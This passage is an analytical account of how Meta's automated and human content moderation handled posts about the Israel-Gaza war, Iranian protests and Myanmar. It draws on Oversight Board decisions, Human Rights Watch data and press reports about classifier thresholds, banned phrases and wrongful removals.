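After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and the start of Israel's military campaign in Gaza, Meta made its moderation software more aggressive. Commentators sometimes conflate two accounts of this change. Meta gave one to the Oversight Board, and the other comes from a Wall Street Journal report of 21 October. US Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted that report in a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarised it.

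| | Meta's account to the Oversight Board | The Journal's report |
|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Removed content automatically | Hid comments |
| Rules | Hate speech, incitement, bullying, graphic violence | Hateful or inflammatory comments |
| Where | Israel and Gaza, in all languages | Much of the Middle East, with a lower threshold for the Palestinian territories |
| Threshold | Lowered, but no figures given | From 80 to 40 per cent, then to 25 per cent for the Palestinian territories |

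The two accounts appear to describe separate measures, so they don't contradict each other, but they support different conclusions about unequal treatment. Meta says it made its removal classifiers stricter for everyone in Israel and Gaza, whatever language they wrote in. The Journal reports that Meta set a lower threshold for Palestinians than for their neighbours. The 25 per cent figure is therefore evidence about hidden comments, and citing it as the threshold for removing posts would be a mistake.

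Under the lower threshold, Meta hid comments that scored between 25 and 40 per cent if they came from the Palestinian territories, but not if they came from Lebanon. If the scores were accurate, between 60 and 75 per cent of the comments in this range broke no rule.

According to Ynetnews, a Meta spokesperson told the Journal that a larger share of comments from Palestinian areas broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to match its results elsewhere. On this view, a policy is fair if readers in Ramallah and Beirut see about the same amount of abuse. But one could also call a policy fair if it treats the same comment the same way wherever its author lives, and the lower threshold clearly did not. When violations are more common in one place than another, a company usually has to choose between these two kinds of fairness.

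Meta's explanation also depends on how it counted violations. If it relied on a classifier that misread Palestinian Arabic, as BSR suspected the software used in 2021 had done, some of the extra violations it counted were not real, and the lower threshold would have hidden even more harmless comments. In a separate error at the time, Instagram's automatic translation rendered some profiles that contained the word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic for "praise be to God" as "Palestinian terrorists". Meta apologised and blamed a bug.

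### Two videos from the war

Daily appeals to the Oversight Board that users marked as related to the Middle East and North Africa nearly tripled after the war began, according to The National's *Meta oversight board to review violent Israel Gaza content* (2023). For the first time, the Board used its expedited procedure, in which a panel of five members decides a case within 30 days. It chose to review two videos, the hostage footage that Meta's software had removed under a blanket rule and one from Gaza City.

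In the second week of November, an Instagram user posted a video of the aftermath of a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital. It showed injured and lifeless people on the ground, including children, and one child with a severe head wound. The caption, in Arabic and English, condemned the attack and tagged human rights and news organisations. Meta's software removed the video under a rule against showing internal organs outside a medical setting. Software also rejected the user's appeal.

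According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision, when people finally watched the video, Meta could not say for certain that it showed any internal organs. Meta added that even if it had, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen, because the user was raising awareness of the violence. The removal was therefore wrong under both Meta's own policy and human rights standards, whereas removing the hostage video had been correct under the policy at the time.

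In a summary of the two rulings, the Oversight Board suggested that Meta's lower threshold for removing graphic content may have contributed to the error. But Meta said it had rejected the appeal because its classifiers showed "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rule, so the video might have been removed under the ordinary threshold too. If so, restoring that threshold would not protect similar footage, but having people review appeals would.

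The policy's stated aims allow graphic images that document abuses, but its rule on internal organs banned all videos showing them and gave reviewers no option to add a warning screen. Meta's software also did not appear to be set up to add one when a caption condemned the violence. After restoring the post, Meta put a copy of the video in a matching bank that leaves identical videos up behind a warning screen and limits them to adults. The matching technology that spreads a wrongful removal can therefore also spread a correction once someone has reviewed the video.

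The Board treated the two emergencies differently. It accepted the strict removal of hostage videos in the first week because Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad were broadcasting their captives, and because people feared livestreamed executions. In Gaza in November, the issue was residents' footage rather than the armed groups' propaganda. Few journalists could enter the territory, the internet kept failing, and this footage was one of the main sources of information about harm to civilians. The Board concluded that safety did not justify erring toward removing footage that raised awareness of possible war crimes. It welcomed Meta's decision to withhold some strikes, but pointed out that this does not let people see the footage again.

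The hostage decision also returned to a problem from the Al Jazeera case. Around 20 October, Meta began to allow hostage footage that condemned the kidnappings, but only from accounts in cross-check. The Oversight Board objected that Meta had always presented cross-check as a way to prevent mistakes, and was now using it to give selected users more permissive rules. Meta told the public about the exception on 5 December, more than six weeks after first applying it, and until then users with ordinary accounts would have had no way of knowing which rule applied.

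Removal can also destroy evidence. Meta said it keeps rule-breaking content for one year. The Board urged Meta to preserve material on possible war crimes for longer and in a more accessible form, because investigations and trials can take much more than a year.

### The cases that Human Rights Watch collected

The Board's two videos cannot show how common such errors were. The largest collection of individual cases comes from Human Rights Watch's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). In October 2023 the organisation publicly asked, in English, Arabic and Hebrew, for examples of suppressed posts about Israel and Palestine from any point of view. Its researchers reviewed 1,285 emailed reports by 28 November and added several public cases. They looked at screenshots, platform notices and other context, and excluded any case they could not substantiate or whose content they could not confirm was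 peaceful. This left 1,050 cases on Facebook and Instagram, from more than 60 countries. The suppressed content supported Palestine in 1,049 of them and Israel in one.

That ratio does not measure bias, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. People chose whether to report, and those who follow a human rights organisation may differ from other users. Nobody knows how many posts of each kind people published. The researchers did not set out to study harmful posts that stayed up, so they could not compare wrongful removals with missed violations. They also judged posts by whether the content was peaceful, which is closer to a human rights standard than to Meta's rules. Most of the content was in English, so the collection reveals little about how well Meta's software processes Arabic. Human Rights Watch called the censorship "systemic and global". Its cases show that similar errors recurred in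 many countries, but not what share of pro-Palestinian posts Meta suppressed.

The collection is more informative about the kinds of errors people encountered. Meta cited its spam rule most often, and in hundreds of cases it removed comments such as "Free Palestine", "Ceasefire Now" and "From the river to the sea, Palestine will be free" as spam. A spam filter can easily misclassify a widely repeated slogan. One user described comments disappearing after a few hours on the first day and almost immediately on the next. The user then could not like news posts about Palestine, and eventually could not reply to comments on their own posts.

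Meta also removed pictures of dead Palestinians under its rule on nudity and sexual activity. The dead were clothed in every case the researchers reviewed. Several users had posted the same photograph of a father killed in Gaza with his daughter in his arms. Because many users reported the same error for this image, a matching bank may have applied the error to other copies, although the public record does not confirm this.

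Hundreds of other cases involved the rule on dangerous organisations. In one, Instagram removed a user's repost of a Turkish broadcaster's report, in which Gaza's health ministry announced that Israeli forces had ordered a children's hospital to evacuate. Human Rights Watch presumed that Instagram removed it because the ministry belonged to a government led by Hamas. The rule allowed neutral discussion and news reporting, but Meta removed posts by default if the author's intention was unclear. This default is easy to automate, because software often cannot determine why someone shared a report, but users can lose posts that the rule allows if they don't make their intention clear.

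In more than 300 cases, users provided evidence that they could not appeal, often because the button did not work or was missing. Several hundred reported "shadow banning", meaning that their posts reached far fewer people and they were not notified. Some supplied screenshots showing a sudden fall in views or that their account had vanished from search results, while others only suspected it. Meta had disclosed a bug that reduced the reach of some Instagram stories and said on 18 October that it had fixed the problem, but complaints continued. Views can also fall for innocent reasons, such as followers losing interest, so these reports are weaker evidence than a removal notice.

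The role of automation is also partly inferred. When a comment disappears almost instantly, software has probably removed it, but the user has no way to know. Human Rights Watch pointed to Meta's statement that its tools find over 90 per cent of violating content before anyone reports it. That figure measures detection, and a person may still have made the final decision in some of those cases.

### One word and one slogan

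Much of the dispute over the rule on dangerous organisations concerned the Arabic word *shaheed*, which usually translates as "martyr" but which people also use to honour someone who has died unexpectedly. Meta removed posts that used the word to refer to anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, because it treated this use as praise. It did not remove the word on its own, or when it referred to anyone else.

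In February 2023 Meta asked the Oversight Board for advice on this policy. The Board's *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*, published in March 2024, reports Meta's view that the word probably accounts for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. The Board found that the policy restricted expression disproportionately, and recommended that Meta stop presuming that the word is praise. It said Meta should remove a post that calls a listed person *shaheed* only if the post breaks another rule or contains one of three signals of violence: a picture of a weapon, a stated intention or call to use or carry one, or a reference to an attack that is on Meta's list. Even then, the Board said, Meta should allow the post if it reports the news, discusses the person neutrally or condemns them.

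Suppose a resident of Gaza writes that "the *shaheed* who ran our water department" has died, and the man was a Hamas official on Meta's list. Meta would remove the post under the old rule but leave it up under the new one, unless it also included something like a photograph of him with a rifle. Because Meta does not publish its list, the resident may not know that the official is on it. This makes it hard for either version of the rule to meet the human rights requirement that people can foresee what a rule forbids.

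The change carries a safety risk, which critics of the Board's opinion stressed. CyberWell's *Shaheed* describes the opinion as loosening the policy on glorifying violence. The group, which monitors antisemitism online, had given the Board an analysis of 300 Facebook posts containing the word. It chose posts it had already flagged as very likely to be antisemitic, so the sample cannot show how people usually use the word. But all the posts were live on Facebook while the stricter policy was in force. If they did break Meta's rules, the policy was missing real violations while removing harmless posts.

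Meta had proposed a similar reform, but with six signals of violence where the Board wanted three. Meta's extra signals included military language and references to arson or looting. According to its *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed” (شهيد)*, Meta then labelled a sample of real posts from markets where the word is common. It found that the Board's three signals caught the most potentially harmful content without restricting speech disproportionately, and in July 2024 it agreed to adopt them. It did not publish the sample size or the error rates. In August 2025, Meta confirmed in *Expanding Free Expression Across Cultural and Civic Discourse* that it had changed the policy.

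The slogan "From the river to the sea" raises a similar question about ambiguous language. It refers to the area between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean Sea, which covers Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. The Oversight Board's *Posts That Include “From the River to the Sea”* (2024) concerned three English-language posts from November 2023, all of which Meta had left up. One was an image of watermelon slices that spelled out the phrase. It received about 8 million views, and 937 users reported it.

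The Board agreed that none of the three broke the rules. Its majority held that the phrase has several meanings, from a demand for equal rights to a call for Israel's violent destruction, and that Meta should look for other signs of hatred or violence in the post. The majority objected to using the phrase even to flag posts for review. A minority wanted Meta to presume that the phrase glorifies Hamas unless the user clearly shows otherwise. Hamas included it in its 2017 charter, and the minority argued that the October 2023 attack had changed how people should understand it.

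The minority's presumption would be simple to automate because software can find the phrase with a word list. The exception would be harder, because software would have to understand the rest of the post, including sarcasm and images, to decide whether the user was clearly distancing themselves from Hamas. Mistakes would therefore tend to affect people who meant the phrase peacefully and did not think to add a disclaimer. The majority's approach is more likely to miss support for the October attack, because a supporter can post the phrase alone and rely on its ambiguity.

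Automation also helped keep posts up in these cases. Meta's systems closed several of the reports because they did not rank them high enough for human review within 48 hours, and automated tools closed all the appeals. Meta could therefore leave a phrase up after hate speech complaints and still remove the same phrase as spam, as the cases from Human Rights Watch show. A ruling on what the hate speech rule permits does not prevent such removals, because the spam filter does not apply that rule.

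### What Meta changed after the review

Soon after the review, Meta acted on one of the clearest gaps by launching a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech, according to *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*. A new classifier can reduce missed violations, but whether Hebrew and Arabic are treated more equally depends on how accurate classification is in each language.

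In its final update of December 2025, Meta (2025) reported that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations by June of that year, was still working on one, and would take no further action on four. The 16 include four measures that Meta says it had completed by September 2022, when BSR published its review. They also include at least one recommendation that Meta had agreed to implement only in part, to expand the channels through which trusted organisations can report urgent problems. Meta also noted that its response did not mean it accepted BSR's findings.

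One of the recommendations Meta abandoned came from the Oversight Board's "From the River to the Sea" decision, which urged the company to track how much content attacks people because of a particular characteristic, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts. Meta cited limited resources and other priorities. Without these figures, neither Meta nor its critics can tell whether attacks on Jews or on Muslims increase in the next crisis, or which of them the software misses more often.

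Meta also stopped work on giving users more specific reasons for a strike, though it said it already gave them in the vast majority of cases. The unfinished recommendation was to publish how many formal reports Meta receives from governments about posts that are legal but may break its own rules. The subject was still current in 2026, when The Intercept published *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*.

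The most promising change for Arabic speakers came in November 2024, when Meta launched a system that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritizes sending it to moderators likely to understand it. This could prevent errors like the one in the Al Jazeera case, where an appeal went to someone who spoke no Arabic. Better decisions by reviewers should also produce better training data and, in time, better classifiers. But routing can't help a post that no person reviews, such as the Al-Shifa video, because software both removed it and rejected the appeal.

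Meta wrote that it expected the new system to make enforcement in Arabic dialects more accurate, but its update gave no error rates from before or after the launch. In its opinion on *shaheed*, the Board had recommended that Meta publish performance figures, comparable across languages or regions, for the classifiers it uses for the dangerous organisations rule. Meta replied that it would continue to check the classifiers' accuracy but, "due to a number of limitations", did not intend to collect and share such data.

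## What happened to Iranian protest slogans and footage?

The invented chant "Death to the General" has a real counterpart in Iran, "marg bar Khamenei", directed at the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. *Marg bar* literally means "death to" in Persian, but protesters also use it to mean "down with". Crowds chanted the slogan in the protests of 2017, 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2022.

In mid-July 2022, someone posted a cartoon in a Facebook group that supported freedom for Iran. It showed Khamenei's beard forming a fist around a blindfolded woman in chains, and the caption applied *marg bar* to the "anti-women Islamic government" and its "filthy leader Khamenei". The post came a few days before the National Day of Hijab and Chastity, when the state celebrates compulsory head covering and its critics protest.

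According to the Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023), another user reported the post as hate speech, and a human reviewer removed it as a threat of violence. The post's author, who already had strikes, could not post on Facebook for seven days or in groups for thirty, and Meta notified them of only the shorter penalty. Software closed the appeal without anyone reading it. Meta restored the post in August, after the Board had taken up the case. By then the day of protest had passed and both penalties had ended.

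### A phrase, a name and a confidential list

The reviewer had followed instructions. Meta generally let people write "death to" someone because it considered the phrase a wish, not a statement of intent. But its internal guidance required reviewers to remove the phrase if the target was a "high-risk person", even when the rest of the post showed that the author did not mean it literally. The confidential list of high-risk categories included heads of state, election candidates, activists and journalists. Meta had published its rules in Persian that February without mentioning the exception or the list.

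The literal reading in this case therefore followed from the policy and was not a mistake by a reviewer or a classifier. The guidance required checking only whether a post contained a certain phrase and a certain kind of target. When the target is a famous ruler, a word list can detect both about as well as a person can.

Meta knew the rule worked poorly in Iran. It had already suspended the rule for this slogan three times, during protests over fuel prices in 2019, an election in 2021, and protests over water shortages that same year. Mahsa Alimardani, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, documented more than 200 removals of Instagram posts during the water protests, according to the BBC's *Instagram moderators say Iran offered them bribes to remove accounts* (2022).

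Meta became more reluctant to make such exceptions after Russia invaded Ukraine. In March 2022 it temporarily allowed some posts that called for the death of the Russian or Belarusian president. After the news leaked, it banned calls for the death of any head of state (Reuters, *Meta narrows guidance to restrict calls for death of a head of state*, 2022). Meta later told the Board that public criticism of an earlier crisis exception had made it more hesitant to allow a phrase for everyone.

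In May 2022 Meta chose a compromise for Iran, under which it would remove "marg bar Khamenei" posts without issuing a strike. However, only its internal policy teams could withhold the strike. When an outsourced reviewer removed a post for the same words, as happened with the cartoon, the strike was automatic.

### The takedowns of 2022

That same month, protests broke out in several provinces after the government cut food subsidies. Iranian state media barely covered them, and Instagram was the last big foreign social network the government had not blocked. From 12 May, users reported that Instagram was removing large numbers of protest posts. Instagram told 1500tasvir, a popular account run by opposition activists, that it was limiting the account to "protect our community".

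All the removed posts appeared to contain a version of "Death to the dictator" in the caption or audio, according to The Wire. 1500tasvir then adapted by asking followers to listen to the chant in one video, explaining that writing it out would bring censorship. Counts of removals do not include words that people avoid in this way.

The problem returned in the autumn, when protests spread across Iran after Jina Mahsa Amini, 22, died in custody. The morality police had arrested her for wearing an "improper" hijab. Manoto TV, a London-based Persian channel with 10 million Instagram followers, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that Instagram had removed many of its protest videos and blocked it from posting new ones. One removed video showed a crowd chanting "death to the killer patrols", meaning the morality police, so an exception for Khamenei's name alone would not have protected it.

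From July to October 2022, researchers working for the Board found 1,046 public Instagram posts and 400 public Facebook posts with the hashtag #MetaBlocksIranProtests. These figures count public complaints, not the posts Meta removed.

Meta also removed posts under its rule on dangerous organisations. It lists Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces that helps suppress protests, as one of these organisations, but its systems removed posts that attacked the Guards too. The Wire's writer had worked with exiled rappers whose album art criticised the Guards, and Meta repeatedly took the art down.

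### Software or reviewers?

No public figure exists for how many of these removals were automated. Meta confirmed to rights groups that it uses lists of phrases, images and audio to remove posts automatically, but a person removed the Khamenei cartoon. Much of the public dispute concerned Telus International, a contractor whose Persian-speaking moderators worked in Germany. One of them said the company had more than 400 Iranian employees reviewing Persian posts, according to Iran International.

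A current and a former moderator told the BBC that Iranian intelligence officials had offered them money to delete activists' accounts. Meta said it had no evidence for this, Telus said it believed the claims were false, and a third moderator said their colleagues were decent people who followed the guidelines. But all three moderators thought Instagram had probably removed some protest videos because of the chant "Death to Khamenei". Meta's rule could therefore explain many of the takedowns, whether or not anyone took a bribe.

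The current and former moderators also said that Meta audited only about a tenth of their decisions. Meta replied that it audited a random sample every week and found high accuracy. Both statements can be true, but high accuracy would not prove that protest speech was safe from removal, because audits check decisions against Meta's own guidance. If a reviewer had removed every post saying "Death to Khamenei", an audit would have counted each removal as correct.

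Random audits are also weak at exposing deliberate abuse. Suppose a reviewer makes 10,000 decisions and 20 of them are favours to a government. An audit of one decision in ten would include about two of the favours, which would lower the reviewer's measured accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

The Board asked Meta how accurately it enforced the rule on violent threats in Persian, and how often software closed Persian appeals compared with English ones. Meta answered both questions only in part.

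After a public discussion with Meta in June 2022, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 had already written a set of recommendations, *Iran*, with Access Now and the Center for Human Rights in Iran. The groups called on Meta to explain what its automated lists contained and when it made exceptions for violent language. They also wanted a fast way to reverse mistakes that did not depend on how well known the user was.

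In a recent example, Instagram had blocked searches for #IWillLightACandleToo, a hashtag honouring the 176 people killed when Iran shot down a passenger plane in 2020. Meta said other people had used the hashtag on posts that broke its rules. The company fixed the problem after many complaints and heavy press coverage, which most users could not have generated. The groups also urged the Oversight Board to take a case about "Death to Khamenei", and the Board selected the cartoon case that summer.

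### When does "death to" mean death?

Meta had restored the cartoon under its newsworthiness allowance, which lets a post that breaks a rule stay up if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. In January 2023 the Board held that the post had never broken the rule. Meta's allowance covered only that post, and the company granted just 68 allowances worldwide in the year to June 2022, while the Board estimated that people had used the slogan many thousands of times in recent months. If the slogan is not a threat, all those posts should stay up without special permission.

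A call for a named person's death can be a real threat. Rulers are sometimes assassinated, and even if nearly everyone who repeats a slogan means it politically, a moderator cannot be sure that everyone does. Meta argued that at its scale it needs "bright-line" rules, which sometimes remove speech that a closer look would show to be harmless.

The Board agreed that heads of state can be at high risk and that Meta should generally remove "death to" statements about people in danger, but it judged the cartoon to be different because of its context. Language experts confirmed that Iranians commonly use the slogan to criticise the political system. The author was not a public figure, and the rest of the post was about the treatment of women. Meta itself had concluded that the author was not calling for violence and that the risk was low.

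The Board would treat "Marg bar Salman Rushdie" as much more dangerous, even though it uses the same phrase in the same language, because the novelist lives under a fatwa calling for his death and an attacker had recently tried to kill him. It would also want Meta to quickly remove "death to" statements about politicians during an event like the riot of 6 January 2021 at the US Capitol, because the politicians were clearly at risk and English speakers rarely use the phrase as a mere slogan. The Rushdie case is harder for software because only knowledge of the target's situation distinguishes it from the protest slogan.

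The Board said reviewers should consider whether people habitually use the phrase rhetorically, whether the whole post criticises a government, whether there are protests, and whether the state represses dissent. The first two factors help to distinguish a slogan from a threat. The last is less convincing. Repression makes it more harmful to silence protesters by mistake, but it does not show that a particular threat is empty, and a persecuted person may have more reason to mean it.

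Allowing the slogan would remove little protection, because a post that added a weapon, a place or a plan could still break the rule. Meta had also undermined its own position in September 2022 by allowing Iranians to write "I will kill whoever kills my sister/brother", which the Board considered more directly threatening than "death to".

### One slogan allowed, other phrases removed

On 23 January 2023 Meta began to allow "marg bar Khamenei" in the context of Iran's ongoing protests and searched for earlier removals to reverse the strikes, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader*. Meta promised to report each year how many broad exceptions like this it grants, but it did not plan to announce when they expire, so Iranians had no reliable way to know when it would consider the protests over.

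Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports an effect that the Board measured using CrowdTangle, Meta's former research tool. After the decision, the number of Instagram posts containing the phrase rose by about 30 per cent, a statistically significant increase. Facebook pages and groups showed no statistically significant change. The Instagram result is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new rule from the effect of changes in the protests. It also doesn't distinguish posts that Meta restored or left up from new posts by people who now felt free to use the phrase. The Board had asked for the number of posts restored and accounts affected, and in June 2023 Meta was still deciding which figures it could share.

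The exception was also narrow. In July 2023 an Instagram user posted a video of a man confronting an Iranian woman who was not wearing a hijab. The caption praised her and included a phrase that Meta translated as "it is not far to make you into pieces". A classifier flagged the post, reviewers disagreed about it, and it stayed up, partly because of a technical error. After a user reported it, the classifier flagged it again, and a team that knew Persian and the region removed it as a threat against the man.

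In *Iranian Woman Confronted on Street*, a March 2024 decision, the Oversight Board found that the phrase expressed anger at the regime. The Board thought that any violence resulting from the post would most likely be committed by the state against the woman and the person who posted it.

People who knew the language had already judged this post, so better routing of posts to reviewers, which Meta later introduced for Arabic dialects, would not have saved it. Meta still required reviewers to remove any post that contained a threat and a target, and did not let them consider whether the threat was credible. The Board warned that automation would probably amplify such mistakes. It recommended a crisis measure that would protect figurative statements in general, so that Meta would not have to approve slogans one at a time.

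### Threatening posts with peaceful words

Large protests began again in late December 2025. The authorities cut internet access from 8 January 2026, and security forces carried out mass killings. Reported death tolls range from 5,000 to more than 20,000.

In early January, an Instagram user posted a video of what appears to be a motorcycle convoy of security personnel riding through a city. The caption included a promise to sacrifice everything for the country and its regime, and the hashtags included #Protest and #Unrest. The Oversight Board's *Pro-Iranian Government Posts* (2026) also covers a June 2025 image of a man in military-style clothing telling unnamed opponents that "we've been waiting for you". Users reported both posts, and Meta left them up.

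A user who appealed called the posts "coercive propaganda" that threatened dissenters. Read literally, the January post is peaceful, since the speaker offers only his own life, but a promise of loyalty from armed men can frighten the people those men are shooting. The Rabat factors, which favoured the cartoonist, give more reason for concern here because the speakers may belong to a force that has the means to kill and is already using them. The June image is harder to read as a threat to protesters because it appeared six months before the protests began.

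Both accounts were less than two months old, and their usernames contained a code associated with a pro-Iranian hacking group. The Board therefore also wants to examine how Meta handles possible state influence operations. Meta's *Pro-Iranian Government Posts* (2026) explains only that the posts did not break its misinformation rule, which does not address the complaint about threats. The Board selected the case on 30 June 2026, and no decision seems to have appeared by early December.

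### The hospital and the morgues

Meta removed footage of the crackdown's victims. In February 2026, a self-described professional journalist posted an Instagram video of severely injured and apparently dead people at a hospital in Tehran, filmed on 8 January. Another user posted similar footage from morgues in Mashhad, where people had died on 9 January, and hoped it would help families find their relatives' bodies. Both captions warned viewers about the content.

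Meta removed two graphic videos from Iran and restored them only after the Oversight Board raised the cases. The Board's *Graphic Videos From Iran* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that Meta admitted both removals were mistakes under its own policy, since the captions raised awareness of abuses and the bodies were in bags in a medical setting. The Board did not say whether software or reviewers made the mistakes.

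Meta's rule against showing exposed organs outside a medical setting, which it had misapplied to the Al-Shifa video, also covers burning people and throat-slitting. A classifier can learn to recognise such images, but the images alone do not show why someone posted them. Meta's practice is to "remove content by default" and allow it with a warning when there is more context. Meta removed the Iranian videos even though their captions gave a place, a date and a warning.

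The same thing had happened to footage from Syria. In December 2024 a Facebook user posted a video of people being beaten, stabbed and set on fire, with an Arabic caption blaming "the Party of Satan", apparently meaning the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. According to the Oversight Board's *Footage of Massacres in Syria*, Meta removed the video, then restored it behind a warning screen when the Board asked about it. The Board had earlier recommended that Meta allow footage of dead bodies behind such a screen whenever users share it to document human rights abuses, but Meta had declined.

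A warning screen covers the video until the viewer chooses to open it, and Meta also limited the two Iranian videos to adults. This protects people who don't want to see a corpse while they scroll, and leaves the footage available to relatives, reporters and investigators. Under the three-part test, a screen is less intrusive than removal, so Meta would need a strong reason to remove a video. It may have one, because a screen doesn't protect the dignity of the person in the video or help a family that doesn't want strangers to watch. A screen also doesn't stop a militia from using images of its victims to terrorise others, so a rule that allowed all graphic footage behind a screen would be too simple.

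### Keeping the evidence

Restoring a video later cannot undo all the damage from removing it. The Oversight Board pointed out that such videos are most valuable in the hours and days after the events, when relatives are searching for the missing and reporters are trying to establish what happened. Each surviving video becomes more important when a government shuts down the internet. In a separate decision about an AI-generated post, the Board also noted that during the 2026 crisis in Iran people had presented fake videos as real and dismissed real ones as fake. Investigators can answer such claims more easily if they can examine the original upload.

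Under the one-year limit that Meta described in 2023, a video removed in February 2026 would be deleted by February 2027. ARTICLE 19 and its partners asked in 2022 that Meta at least preserve what it removes from crisis zones. The Board went further in a case about Armenian prisoners of war, recommending that Meta preserve evidence of atrocities and grave human rights violations, share it with "competent authorities" where appropriate, and publish its procedure for doing so. In 2024, Meta told the Board that it had a new approach to retaining such material and briefed the Board on the details, but Meta has not published them. Outside investigators therefore can't tell which videos Meta keeps, for how long, or how to request them.

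A video preserved in a closed archive may help a prosecutor years later, but without public access it will not help a family in Mashhad find a body this week. An archive can also endanger protesters, because footage of a policeman firing may show the faces of the protesters in front of him. Iran's police and courts, which would ordinarily investigate a killing, could use the same video to find the witnesses. Any procedure for sharing evidence would have to exclude the governments that the footage implicates.

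## What does Myanmar show about removing too much and too little at once?

In Myanmar, Facebook first became notorious for leaving hate speech up. In August 2017 the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson in the western state of Rakhine, which drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice ruled, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to Solomon's *The ICJ Has Ruled on Myanmar’s Genocide. What About Facebook?* (2026), the judges examined a network of 43 Facebook pages that belonged to the military or had links to it. Between July and December 2017, 36 of them published more than 10,000 pieces of hate speech, which called the Rohingya animals and a threat to the survival of Buddhism. The commander-in-chief's office alone had about 2.9 million followers.

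The court treated this campaign as circumstantial evidence that the army intended genocide. But by fourteen votes to one it rejected the claim that the posts were direct incitement to genocide, because it was not satisfied that the people who posted them meant to destroy the group or that the posts directly called for genocide. A platform that removed only direct calls to kill would therefore have left much of the campaign up. Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has a lower threshold because it also covers incitement to discrimination and hostility. Much of the danger also came from who was speaking and how often, and software that scores one post at a time is poorly suited to detecting this.

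The court hears only disputes between states, so it could not rule on Facebook's own responsibility. The company has admitted that it was "too slow to prevent misinformation and hate" (quoted by the news outlet DMG in 2021). Amnesty International's *Myanmar* (2022) made the more serious charge that the company's algorithms had actively promoted content inciting violence against the Rohingya.

After 2017, critics pressed Facebook to remove more. It hired over 100 Burmese-speaking moderators and built software to detect hatred, as Perrigo reported in *Facebook Tried to Ban Myanmar’s Military* (2021). Some of its tools were very crude. Victoire Rio and Htaike Htaike Aung of the Tech Accountability Initiative described one in a comment included in the Oversight Board's *Public Comment Appendix for 2021-007-FB-UA*. In 2017, they wrote, Facebook added *kalar*, a slur against people of Indian descent,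 to a list of banned words for Myanmar. The same string of letters appears in the Burmese words for "chickpea", "table" and "to cure", so Facebook removed posts containing those words en masse. They also wrote that Facebook made automation the default for moderating Burmese in 2020, and that wrongful removals then rose significantly, during an election and then a coup.

Lowering a confidence threshold reduces missed violations but increases wrongful removals, while a tool that handles a language poorly makes many errors of both kinds. A list of banned words that includes *kalar* deletes posts about chickpeas but misses a false story that Muslims are plotting to take over the country, because the story can be told without the slur.

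### Four banned armies

In February 2019 Facebook designated four ethnic armed groups as dangerous organisations: the Arakan Army, the Kachin Independence Army, the Ta'ang National Liberation Army and the Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army. It banned them from the platform and promised to remove all "praise, support and representation" of them, saying there was clear evidence that they had attacked civilians. Arab News reported at the time that none of the four had signed the government's ceasefire and that all had often fought Myanmar's army.

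Facebook banned the army as a whole two years later, on 24 February 2021, three weeks after the army had overthrown the elected government, according to Just Security's *Beyond the Coup in Myanmar* (2021). In its announcement, Facebook (2021) called the risks of allowing the military on its platforms "too great". It had removed some officers and military pages from August 2018 but held the rest to its ordinary rules. Until the full ban, the blanket rule against praise had covered the four groups but not the army they were fighting, which UN investigators had already accused of genocidal intent.

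Praising an armed group took on a different meaning after the coup, because some ethnic armies joined the resistance and many people who opposed the coup now saw them as protectors. By May 2021, neither the junta nor the elected government in exile classed the Arakan Army as a terrorist group, but Facebook still banned it, according to DT Next's *FB continues ban on Myanmar anti-coup groups* (2021), which relayed a report by the news site Rest of World.

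Suppose a teacher who has fled the city after a protest thanks Kachin soldiers on Facebook for sheltering her. The 2019 wording would require Facebook to remove her post as praise. Human rights law very probably protects it, since thanking someone for shelter is not incitement. The designation still had a purpose, because a group that joins a popular cause may keep harming civilians and may use Facebook to recruit or threaten people. But Facebook could have kept the groups' own accounts off the platform and removed posts celebrating attacks on civilians without banning the teacher's thanks. A list of organisations also reflects a judgment made at a particular time, and software will keep applying it until someone at the company revisits it.

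In April 2021 Facebook introduced rules for both sides of the new conflict in Myanmar. Users could not praise the military for arrests or violence against civilians, or praise protesters who attacked the security forces. But Facebook did not enforce its rules consistently. The campaign group Global Witness searched Facebook for the army's name in Burmese and liked the first page in the results. It then liked the first five related pages Facebook suggested, and three of the five contained posts that broke the company's rules. One post the group found offered $10 million for the capture, "dead or alive", of a woman it accused of burning down a factory. A check of so few pages cannot show how common such posts were. But Facebook's software was recommending the pages to a new reader, which is worse than failing to find them.

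### A post about taxes

In the month Facebook introduced those rules, it also removed a post about how to cut off the army's money. The author, a self-described activist, proposed sending tax revenue to a committee of legislators who opposed the coup. About 500,000 people saw the post, about 6,000 shared it, and nobody reported it.

The Oversight Board's 2021 decision *Myanmar bot* explains how Facebook removed the post. Facebook's systems had automatically sampled one person's reshare of it to train a classifier, and a reviewer labelled the reshare as hate speech. The label was meant only as training data, but Facebook also deleted the reshare, and an internal bot then found the original and sent it for review. Two more reviewers judged that the original broke the rule, and a fourth rejected the author's appeal. All four reviewers belonged to Facebook's Burmese team. The author suspected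 that the army's informants had reported the post.

The disputed phrase was *sout ta-yote*, which Facebook translated as "fucking Chinese". It appeared in a sentence about people in Hong Kong who had moved their banking to Britain. Facebook's rule prohibited swearing at people because of their national origin but allowed swearing at countries, and in Burmese *ta-yote* can mean either China or Chinese people. In such cases, Facebook's unpublished default was to count the phrase as an attack on people unless the user made clear that they meant only the state. In a language that uses one word for both, this default means that Facebook treats a great deal of swearing at the Chinese government as hate speech.

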